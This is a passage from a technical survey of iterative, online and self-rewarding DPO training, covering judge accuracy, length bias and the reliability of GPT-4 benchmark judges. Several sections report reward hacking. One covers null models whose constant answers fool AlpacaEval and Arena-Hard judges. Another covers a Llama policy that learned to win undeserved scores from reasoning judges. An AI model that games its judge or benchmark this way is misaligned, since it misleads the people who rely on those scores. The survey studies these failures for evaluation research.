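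Such mistakes appear to have been common in CREAM's experiments. After the second preference round, consecutive models agreed on 92% of pairs, but ranking accuracy was at or below 70% in separate tests. If these figures applied to the same pairs, both models would have been wrong together on at least 22% of them. A model that always preferred the longer answer would have a consistency rate of 1, so CREAM would reduce to ordinary DPO and offer no protection.

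An external judge can catch mistakes that a model shares with its earlier versions. CREAM tested this by replacing the previous model with the external judge, but only for measuring consistency. After one round, Llama-2, the weaker model, had an average accuracy of 50.2% with the external judge and 48.8% with its own earlier version, a small difference. Llama-3 did equally well either way.

More recently, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured the accuracy of models' own grades directly by calculating how often they matched GPT-5's. They tested plain self-rewarding and CREAM on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. On a safety task with ordinary prompts, plain self-rewarding was stable for the larger models.

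This stability disappeared when the team concentrated training on prompts that the model tended to misjudge. Llama-3.2-3B's share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 39.9% over three rounds of plain self-rewarding. CREAM collapsed too, as expected if a model can be consistently wrong.

To isolate the effect of judging errors, Zhu and colleagues then changed a controlled share of Llama-3.1-8B's grades and kept the rest of the training the same. With no changes, the model's grades initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and its share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% in three rounds. When they corrected some of the wrong grades, the share of good answers rose to 95.6%. When they added enough errors to lower the initial match to 80.6%, the share rose by only 0.3 points, and when the initial match was 72.1%, it fell by 13.3 points.

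The range in which gains turned into losses was different for Llama-3.2-3B, so these percentages are not general thresholds for useful self-rewarding. Agreement also depends on how good the answers already are. GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the initial answers, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with it 89.9% of the time. That is more often than the model's own grades did, yet such a judge would have produced no preference pairs.

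The same study shows that the loop itself made the errors worse. In a control run, the team froze the judge after the first update, which was identical in both runs. At the 72.1% starting level, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points by the third round when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when it stayed frozen. Updating the judge had helped in J-Zero, but that judge was a separate model, and its training labels did not depend on its own scores. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the judge changed only because the policy was learning from the judge's mistakes.

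*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) likewise describes purely self-generated signals as often unstable and prone to drift. In its method, the small model still judges its own answers, but it compares them with one answer from a stronger teacher model, which serves as a known good example. This costs much less than having the teacher grade every answer, and the small model's training cannot change the example.

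## Iterative and online DPO with a separate reward model

A separate judge does not automatically share the policy's mistakes. In the CREAM experiments, for example, Llama-2 got worse when it ranked its own answers and improved when an external reward model ranked them. All the studies in this section use a separate judge, and nearly all keep it fixed during training. Most date from December 2023 to May 2024.

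In these studies, training on newly generated answers usually worked better than training on a fixed dataset. Three rounds of training with a good reward model tripled an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate, but the same recipe with a weaker reward model did no better than a single offline run. The multi-round experiments stopped after three rounds, so they don't show how a frozen reward model affects longer runs.

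### Fresh answers against a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset may not match what the policy now generates, either because the data came from other models or because training has changed the policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) removed both mismatches by continually sampling from the current policy.

At every training step, the current policy generated two answers to each prompt, a larger language model (the annotator) picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy on the result. The team gave the annotator each pair in both orders and averaged its scores to cancel position bias. The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the annotator was PaLM 2-L, the smallest and largest of the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 that the team used.

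The offline runs used the human preference labels from three public datasets: TL;DR (summarization), Helpfulness and Harmlessness. On TL;DR, with Google's Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. Online DPO's win rate overtook it after 4,000 steps and kept rising.

For the human evaluation, the team picked the best checkpoint from each method, so the late collapse of offline DPO does not explain the results. They also tried two other losses, IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and SLiC, which stops training on a pair once the gap is large enough.

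| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

These margins are large, but the online and offline policies differed in more than the freshness of the answers. The offline policies were trained on human labels and the online ones on the choices of a much larger language model, so the online advantage could come from the annotator. Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR run with smaller annotators, and the results suggest that much of the advantage did come from the annotator.

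| Annotator for online DPO | Win rate against SFT model | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

All three runs used equally fresh answers. With an annotator no larger than the policy, online DPO still improved a lot on the SFT model, but it lost to offline DPO in Gemini Pro's comparisons. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. On this task, fresh answers beat human labels on old answers only when the annotator was much stronger than the policy. Weak annotators did better on the Helpfulness task, where a PaLM 2-S policy with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its annotator won 59.4% of comparisons with offline DPO.

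### The same labels for both methods

A second Google DeepMind team removed the difference in judges. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the kind of simulation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced. Tang's team trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" model on human comparisons, then used it both to relabel four preference datasets and to judge the final policies.

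Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, the team fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model, the same size as the policy, to those pairs and used it to rank the policy's new answers. Both methods therefore had the same information about the gold model's preferences, and the online runs never queried the gold model again. It was not obvious that online training would win under these conditions, since its preference model could only extrapolate from the offline data.

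Both methods used the IPO loss. Writing $h(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is lowest when the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by exactly 5, whereas the DPO loss has no such target.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL distance from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit its judge. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at a given distance. Its advantage was clear on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on the chat and harmlessness data. The comparison also favored the offline method, because the team pooled offline results from many settings but used a single configuration online. However, it did not equalize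 compute, and online training uses more because it has to generate answers and train a preference model.

Part of the explanation may be that a separate preference model learns to rank answers better than a policy does. The preference models reached roughly 70 to 90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70% when ranking by implicit reward. However, among the offline policies, accuracy on the preference data had almost no correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote the best answers but ranked the dataset's pairs no better than chance.

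None of the policies could rank its own answers significantly better than chance, either. This is a reason for caution about self-rewarding methods that rely on implicit reward, although these policies were far smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that used it with some success.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Iterative DPO generates new answers only once per round. Tang and colleagues provide the most informative evidence here on whether that delay matters. They saved every pair from an online run, in order, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. As expected, this reproduced the online run, because the new policy started from the same weights and trained on the same data.

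They then shuffled the saved pairs, keeping the prompts, answers and labels the same. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, the chat data, it came much closer to the online result. In most cases, then, online training helped because the policy was trained on each answer at about the time it would have written it, not because the answers were more varied.

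Performance stayed level at first as the amount of shuffling increased, then dropped. This is encouraging for iterative DPO if each round trains only on new answers. One pass through 20,000 new pairs at a batch size of 128 takes about 156 updates, while a full shuffle of the 4,000-step online run moves a pair by 1,333 steps on average. Some recipes, including the three-round one described below, also reuse pairs from earlier rounds, which are further out of date.

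These step counts do not translate directly into a safe length for a round, because models, learning rates and batch sizes differ, and because shuffling shows the policy answers from later versions of itself, which iterative training never does. Shen and colleagues' comparison, in which smaller and more frequent batches did better up to a point, is closer to the practical choice.

Training on better answers helped little when those answers were very different from the policy's own. The team let a fully trained online policy write both answers in every pair, had the gold model rank them, and trained a fresh SFT model on the ranked pairs. The new model barely improved, even though the policy that wrote its data had a very high win rate. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, so that the data resembled what the policy was likely to write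 at the start.

The order of the data seems to matter less for other training methods and for larger models. When the team trained the policy only to imitate the better of two answers, shuffled data did about as well as online training. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the shuffled runs also closed much of the gap on two of three datasets, while runs on the original offline data caught up more slowly. Exactly how fresh the data is may therefore matter less at the sizes common in iterative DPO than it did at 770 million parameters, though fresh data still had an advantage.

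### The three-round recipe

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, developed one of the first full recipes for iterative DPO, along with a theory of why it should work. Several of the same researchers then released a larger version with complete instructions. As Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow*, it runs as follows:

1. Split 60,000 prompts into three sets of 20,000, one for each round.
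2. Have the current policy write 16 answers to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature makes the wording more varied.
3. Score the answers with a fixed reward model and pair the best with the worst. Drop the pair if the two are identical.
4. Run DPO on the pairs from all rounds so far, starting from the previous round's weights, with the original SFT model as the reference.

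Each round therefore generates 320,000 answers to obtain at most 20,000 pairs. Starting each round from the previous round's weights rather than the SFT model halved the training time with no visible loss of quality. The reference model stays the same in every round, whereas Shen and colleagues' scheme updates it along with the policy.

If training only compares answers that the policy already favors, it may miss a different kind of answer that is better. The theory behind the recipe therefore uses two policies. The main policy makes the best use of the comparisons so far, and the second explores answers whose quality is still uncertain.

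To make "uncertain" precise, Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$. The value of comparing policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in round $t$ is then proportional to

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\phi\,\big\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$$

where the matrix $\Sigma_t$ records the feature differences that earlier comparisons have covered. The expression is large when the two policies differ in a direction that the data has barely tested. The second policy should make it as large as possible while staying reasonably close to the main one. Under these assumptions, the number of rounds needed to come near the best policy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

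Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so the recipe pairs the best and worst answers instead. This keeps exploration close to the current policy. The KL divergence between a policy and the best of its $n$ answers is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.2 for eight answers and 1.8 for sixteen.

The substitution is loose because the two answers with the most different scores need not be the ones whose quality is least certain. The reward model may already rank them correctly and with confidence. In practice, "exploration" in this recipe means sampling many varied answers and keeping the ones with the highest and lowest scores.

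### Why several small steps might beat a large one

Xiong and colleagues also give a reason for using several rounds even if the reward model never changes. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. In principle, one can sample from this target by drawing answers from the reference model and accepting each with probability $e^{-(R-r)/\beta}$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward for the prompt.

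If a typical answer falls one point short of the highest reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the acceptance rate is $e^{-10}$, or about one answer in 22,000. If training instead approaches the target in eleven equal steps, each time sampling from the model produced by the previous step, the acceptance rate per step is $e^{-10/11}$, or about 40%. Each intermediate model therefore often writes the answers needed for the next step, while the first model almost never writes the answers needed to reach the target in a single step.

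The test used a 3-billion-parameter model, with the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM as the gold judge. Every method learned from about 77,000 gold-labelled comparisons, so methods with fresh sampling did not get more labels than the others.

| Method | Source of the rankings | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | none | 0.27 |
| Offline DPO | 77,000 gold labels on existing answers | 2.15 |
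| One-step rejection sampling, then DPO | Reward model fitted to the offline labels | 2.25 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling with DPO | Reward model fitted to the offline labels | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO | 25,000 offline and 52,000 fresh gold labels | 2.67 |

The multi-step method gained 0.44 points over offline DPO without any new gold labels. Iterative DPO, in which the gold judge ranked the newly generated answers, gained 0.52. A frozen reward model was therefore enough to get most of the benefit, as long as the policy was updated in stages. The methods ranked in the same order on prompts from a different dataset, where offline DPO scored 1.71, the multi-step method 2.41 and iterative DPO 2.46.

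Xiong and colleagues report that each of the three iterations of iterative DPO reached a higher gold reward than the one before at the same KL distance. The first iteration appears to have used only the offline pairs, which would make two preference rounds by this report's count. The average answer grew from 161 to 243 and then 263 tokens, although offline DPO's answers were nearly as long, at 241.

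GPT-4, used as an independent check, preferred iterative DPO to offline DPO on 42 of 100 prompts, preferred offline DPO on 13, and rated the rest as ties. The check matters because in the iterative arm the gold model both supplied the training labels and scored the result. Since the labels came from the gold model, the policy had no proxy errors to exploit, so this arm doesn't test iterative training with an imperfect reward model.

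### Results at 7 and 8 billion parameters

The same team then trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for three rounds, with UltraRM as an ordinary reward model and GPT-4 Turbo as the benchmark judge. Its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose over the rounds, passing the offline DPO version of Zephyr in the second and ending at 24.2%. The final raw win rate was 30.5%, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM's bias toward long answers caused the gap. With a stronger reward model and a better set of prompts, some written by GPT-4, the method reached an LC win rate of 34.8%.

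*RLHF Workflow* applied the recipe to Llama-3-8B. The team did the supervised fine-tuning itself, starting from the base model, to keep the whole process open and reproducible. It also trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a large mixture of public preference data.

| Model | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 10.2% | 5.6% | 7.69 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8.17 |
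| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 31.3% | 29.1% | 8.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Meta) | 22.9% | 20.6% | 8.16 |

Three rounds raised the SFT model's LC win rate by 21.1 points, an average of about seven per round. These results don't include scores for individual rounds, so they don't show whether the last round helped as much as the first. Offline DPO alone gained 12.3 points, so iteration accounts for at most 8.8 points, or about four standard errors by the rough calculation used earlier.

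Even that figure combines the effects of the iterative run's fresh answers, the new reward model that ranked them, and the three rounds. Dong and colleagues did not report results for a one-round run on all 60,000 prompts, which would have separated the effect of repetition from that of fresh answers.

Changing the reward model had as large an effect as iteration itself. When UltraRM ranked the answers in the same three-round recipe, the LC win rate was 20.7%, slightly below offline DPO's 22.5%. The Arena-Hard score was 24.3%, compared with 22.4% for offline DPO. Three rounds of fresh answers therefore gave little or no advantage over one offline run when the reward model was weaker. UltraRM's scores correlate more strongly with answer length, and it does worse on tests of ranking reasoning and safety answers. It is the larger of the two reward models, at 13 billion parameters, so size is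 a poor guide to which one will train a better policy.

A very small reward model can also be useful. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier Mistral model that reached an LC win rate of 26.4% after iterative DPO with PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The SPPO run, which nearly matched Meta-Rewarding, also used a separate judge. Differences in seed models, losses and prompts make it impossible to rank these methods by their final scores.

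Outside chat, iteration added little to the gains from offline DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.2% for the SFT model to 79.8% with offline DPO and 80.7% with iterative DPO. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, offline DPO scored slightly higher than iterative DPO (61.8% versus 60.4%). On two coding tests, iterative DPO stayed within two points of the SFT model. The training did not damage the model's general abilities, but the large gains were in chat, as in the self-rewarding experiments.

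AlpacaEval scores also depend on how the judge is configured. The same iterative model had an LC win rate of 31.3% with one configuration and 37.2% with another. The 5.9-point difference is two-thirds the size of the model's advantage over offline DPO, so comparisons across papers need the same judge settings as well as the same benchmark.

### Online DPO compared with reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning also trains the policy on answers it has just generated, so it should share any benefit that comes from fresh answers. Guo and colleagues compared four methods on TL;DR by showing human raters one answer from each. The raters preferred the answer from online DPO 58% of the time, from offline DPO 7%, from reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human labels 6%, and from reinforcement learning with one trained on AI labels 3%. The rest were ties.

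The annotator again accounts for much of online DPO's large lead. Online DPO used PaLM 2-L to label every new pair, while reinforcement learning used a frozen reward model trained on earlier labels. To compare the training methods more fairly, the team also ran online DPO with the reward model from the AI-label version of reinforcement learning. Online DPO still did better than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the DPO loss has a real advantage in this setup. But this version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L directly. Replacing the reward model with a large annotator thus made a big difference even with the same loss and sampling.

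Guo and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor performance to the policy drifting away from the answers the reward model was trained on. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the reward model had been less accurate than PaLM 2-L from the start. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the reward model's accuracy both early and late in the policy's training.

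### What a frozen reward model does to later rounds

Tang and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy during training by collecting pairs from ten stages of an online run and counting how often the frozen preference model agreed with the gold model. Accuracy declined as the policy moved away from the original data and was lowest at the end of training. Each measurement used only 64 prompts, which gives a standard error of five or six percentage points, so the trend is more reliable than any single value. The judge still ranked pairs much more accurately than the policies did.

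The choice of reference model affects how far a policy can follow such a judge. Let $\pi_0$ be the SFT model and $r$ the frozen reward model's score, and suppose that every round reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective. After $T$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_T\propto\pi_0\,e^{\,r/\beta}\;\;\text{(fixed reference)}\qquad\qquad\pi_T\propto\pi_0\,e^{\,T r/\beta}\;\;\text{(reference updated each round)}$$

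With a fixed reference, more rounds bring the policy closer to one target, and the gains stop when it gets there. Updating the reference applies the reward again in every round, so three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are equivalent to one at $\beta=0.033$, and ten to one at $\beta=0.01$. The effective KL penalty weakens with each round, and the policy increasingly concentrates on the responses the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates. Xiong and colleagues similarly compare updating the reference to maximizing the reward with no KL penalty.

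Suppose the SFT model writes two answers equally often, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one 0.2 points higher. With a fixed reference and $\beta=0.1$, the worse answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the better one, however many rounds follow. If the reference is updated each round, the worse answer is about 400 times as likely after three rounds.

In practice, a fixed reference restrains the policy less than the exact solution implies. If the judge always ranks two answers the same way, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens. A fixed reference also doesn't prevent overoptimization. Tang and colleagues used one throughout, and the gold win rate still rose and then fell on all four datasets. The 3-billion-parameter policy reached a higher peak than the 770-million-parameter one, but at a similar KL distance, so using a larger policy did not prevent the decline.

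Iterative DPO itself shows only a hint of this decline. Dong and colleagues mention that they could raise two benchmark scores assigned by a language model, the LC win rate to 44.8% and the Arena-Hard score to 35.7%, but that accuracy on the academic tests then dropped significantly. Both scores were well above those of the model they released. They looked at answers to randomly chosen prompts and kept the lower-scoring model. They do not specify whether extra rounds, extra passes over the data or some other change produced the higher scores.

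The published three-round runs are short compared with the online ones. *RLHF Workflow* used at most 60,000 pairs in total. Tang and colleagues used 128,000 in a standard online run, and Guo and colleagues had used 512,000 by the time online DPO overtook offline DPO. That longer run showed no decline, but it used a large language model as the judge and another language model for scoring. The rise and fall in the simulation is therefore the best evidence about a frozen reward model over a long run. It comes from models of at most 11 billion parameters trained in 2024.

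One remedy is to retrain the reward model between rounds, and another is to correct a weaker judge with occasional help from a stronger one. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests the second idea on writing plans for AI alignment experiments, a task with no checkable answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, both writes the plans and serves as the weaker judge, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert and gives the judge written feedback. The baseline is training against the uncorrected judge, and the upper limit is training directly on the expert's scores. The study measures how much of the gap between them a limited number of expert judgments can close.

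## Longer answers and the reliability of GPT-4 as a benchmark judge

It was unclear how much of the gain in the 70B self-rewarding experiment came from longer answers. The most direct evidence on length in iterative training comes from *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, June 2024), which compared iterative DPO with and without a length penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model.

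### A 7B model with and without a length penalty

The seed model was OpenChat-3.5, a chat model based on Mistral. The prompts came from Nectar, a public dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, and the judge was Starling-RM-34B, a reward model trained on Nectar. GPT-4's preferences therefore shaped the training judge, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the results.

The first of the experiment's three iterations trained on the top two existing answers to each Nectar prompt. In the other two, the policy wrote a pair of answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the better one. The penalty applied only in these two preference rounds.

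| Stage | Preference rounds | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 0 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 72.0% |
| Iteration 1 | 0 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 | 73.7% |
| Iteration 2, with penalty | 1 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 | 66.4% |
| Iteration 3, with penalty | 2 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 65.8% |
| Iteration 3, no penalty | 2 | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | not reported |

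Without the penalty, answers became almost three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. One sentence in the paper gives this version's LC win rate as 12%, but the results table gives 45.5%. The raw win rate is 12.1 points higher than the table's figure, so the 12% is almost certainly the gap between the two rates. The penalty therefore improved the LC win rate by 5 points, about two standard errors, rather than the 38 points that the 12% figure would imply.

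The paper includes an answer from the unpenalized model about why the moon is visible by day. The answer explains the reasons, sums up, repeats them as a "step-by-step breakdown", and lists them once more. It also claims that a full moon appears brighter than the sun. The penalized model's answer is much shorter but also has errors, such as saying that the moon is easiest to see by day close to the new moon.

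Answers also became much longer in the last iterations of the Zephyr runs in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), and the length-controlled (LC) win rate fell below its earlier level.

### How the penalty changes the margin

Liu and colleagues added one term to the DPO loss. With $\hat r$ as the implicit reward and $|y|$ as the length of an answer in tokens, the loss on a pair is

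$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LR}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

They set $\alpha=0.02$. The new term acts as a penalty on long chosen answers, although it looks like a bonus for them. When the chosen answer is the longer one, the loss is already low, so training changes the model little.

If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term is 2. Before any training, the loss is then 0.13 instead of the usual 0.69, and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the length term is −2, the loss starts at 2.13 and the weight at 0.88. At first, the policy therefore learns about seven times as strongly from a preference for an answer that is 100 tokens shorter as from a preference for one that is 100 tokens longer.

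Rearranging the formula shows that if the whole bracketed expression comes to match the difference in the reward model's scores, the policy's implicit reward equals the reward model's score minus 0.02 per token. DICE subtracted a similar penalty when choosing its pairs, and Meta-Rewarding also applied its selection rule at that stage. Liu and colleagues' method keeps the same pairs and changes only their influence on training.

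The average score from the reward model rose from −6.57 for the answers in the first iteration to −5.28 in the second and −4.31 in the third. The first figure is for Nectar's existing answers, so only the last two compare versions of the policy. The same reward model also supplied the training labels, so the higher scores confirm that the policy was optimizing its proxy reward, but this would also be true in a run that was overoptimizing.

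### GPT-4 level on one benchmark

Liu and colleagues describe the final model as reaching GPT-4 level, and it did on AlpacaEval 2. The two preference rounds raised the length-controlled win rate by 12.7 and 8.4 points, while response length stayed almost constant. Extra passes over the Nectar pairs brought no significant gain, so the improvement did not come from training longer on the same data.

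The two later rounds that added 21 points on AlpacaEval did not measurably improve the model on Arena-Hard. DPO on the Nectar pairs alone scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard. After two more rounds, the model scored 20.7% with the length penalty and 18.1% without it. Each score has an uncertainty of about two points, so the extra rounds probably made the model worse when the penalty was left out.

On Arena-Hard, the 7B model lost about four in five comparisons to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, however, that same version of GPT-4 has an LC win rate of 35.3%, 15 points below the 7B model's. Both results can be accurate because Arena-Hard's prompts are harder, but in that case the claim of GPT-4-level performance holds only for the simpler requests in AlpacaEval.

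Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by 7.9 points over the two rounds, which is more than four standard errors. TruthfulQA rose from 55.1% to 57.6%, and the average over six such tests fell by about one point. The team did no human evaluation and lists its reliance on GPT-4 as a limitation.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

The case for the 7B model rests on the LC win rate, so it is worth seeing what that number can correct. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model's answers. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

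$$P=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because $\tanh$ levels off, an answer that is already far longer gains little from extra length. The parameter $\gamma_x$ measures the prompt's difficulty and is the same for all models. The regression estimates the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard leaves the old scores unchanged.

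The LC win rate is the average predicted preference over all 805 prompts with $\Delta$ set to zero. Suppose on some prompt the model and prompt terms add to −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76 and the predicted preference is 59%, which falls to 40% when the length term is removed.

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, $\tanh(\Delta/s)$ is close to 1 for almost every prompt, and the length term becomes hard to distinguish from the model term. Dubois and colleagues also use a mild penalty to keep $\phi_m$ small, so when the two terms are hard to separate, the regression attributes the effect to the model term. The 45.5% for the unpenalized 7B model may therefore still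 be too high.

They added that mild penalty because someone could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When the team did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the penalty removed most of the false gain but not all of it.

### What the correlation with Chatbot Arena covers

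The usual argument for the LC win rate is that it agrees with human votes. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (Zhao and colleagues give 0.93 instead of 0.94). The evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Some DPO studies, including *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), cite this correlation as their reason for reporting LC win rates.

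A correlation of 0.98 sounds as if it leaves no room for a badly misjudged model, but it does. The rank correlation of $n$ models is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 38 models, one of them could stand 13 places too high, with the other 37 in the correct order relative to each other, and $\rho$ would still be 0.98. The correlation describes the leaderboard as a whole, while a study of iterative training needs to know about one unusual model.

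The correlation across the 38 models doesn't show whether a rise in one model's score between rounds reflects a rise in human preference. Those models range from weak early chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo, and almost any measure would pick up such large differences in ability. The raw win rate is sensitive to length and still had a correlation of 0.94.

Models trained against a similar judge are the hardest to evaluate reliably. Length predicts human preference reasonably well among models that nobody has optimized for length, but Dubois and colleagues warn that such a feature may predict less once developers optimize against the metric. Consistent with this warning, the models that lost the most places on their leaderboard under length control were open models that had gone through RLHF. One of them, a Mistral model that Snorkel AI had trained with DPO and the PairRM reward model, fell eight places.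 The correction covers only length, so any other bias that the training and benchmark judges share stays in the score.

### A constant answer that beats GPT-4

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how far a score can depart from quality by building "null models", which reply to every prompt with the same fixed text. They developed the text on a different, public set of prompts because they assumed a cheater who could not see the benchmark prompts or the judge's internals.

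| Benchmark | Best constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

In this case, the length correction inflated the score further, because the constant text was short and the regression adjusted its win rate upward. An earlier, handwritten version had a raw win rate of 59.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%.

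The successful texts worked by confusing the judge about what it was comparing. Constant answers that only praised themselves or asked for a high grade won less than 1% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A policy trained with a reward model for two or three rounds is unlikely to produce a text that confuses the judge this way, and anyone who read the answers would notice if it did. The experiment shows that a high score does not prove quality, but it is weak evidence against any particular DPO result.

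More recent work is more worrying, because the exploit arose in ordinary training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against a small judge that reasons before it scores. The policy learned a way of answering that earned undeservedly high scores from the training judge, from the much larger gold-standard judge, and from GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of a newer Arena-Hard, it won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above several frontier models of 2025. The training ran for up to 1,200 steps with no KL penalty, so it optimized against the judge much harder than a few rounds of DPO do.

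### Style and correctness

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge also rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over four judges, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't establish that style decides the verdict, because a judge that prefers an answer overall may give it good marks for everything.

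Their second experiment is better evidence. They took the answers of one strong 8-billion-parameter model, altered them in one respect at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Making one important fact in every answer wrong lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Extreme compression may remove useful content, so part of the 63% drop could be deserved, but a drop of only 13% for a major factual error is hard to defend.

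Feuer and colleagues then tested three models on Arena-Hard and on 19 tests with known correct answers, before and after a single run of offline DPO. The models all started from Llama-3-8B but were fine-tuned on different data.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
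| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by half or more in every case. World knowledge scores fell each time by more than the margin of error, and no change in instruction following exceeded its margin. Only the Magpie model became clearly safer. These runs used one preference dataset and one judged benchmark, and the team cautions against extending the findings to every such benchmark. Still, the pattern matches the iterative experiments, where chat scores rose sharply while knowledge and mathematics scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

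### When the two judges are related

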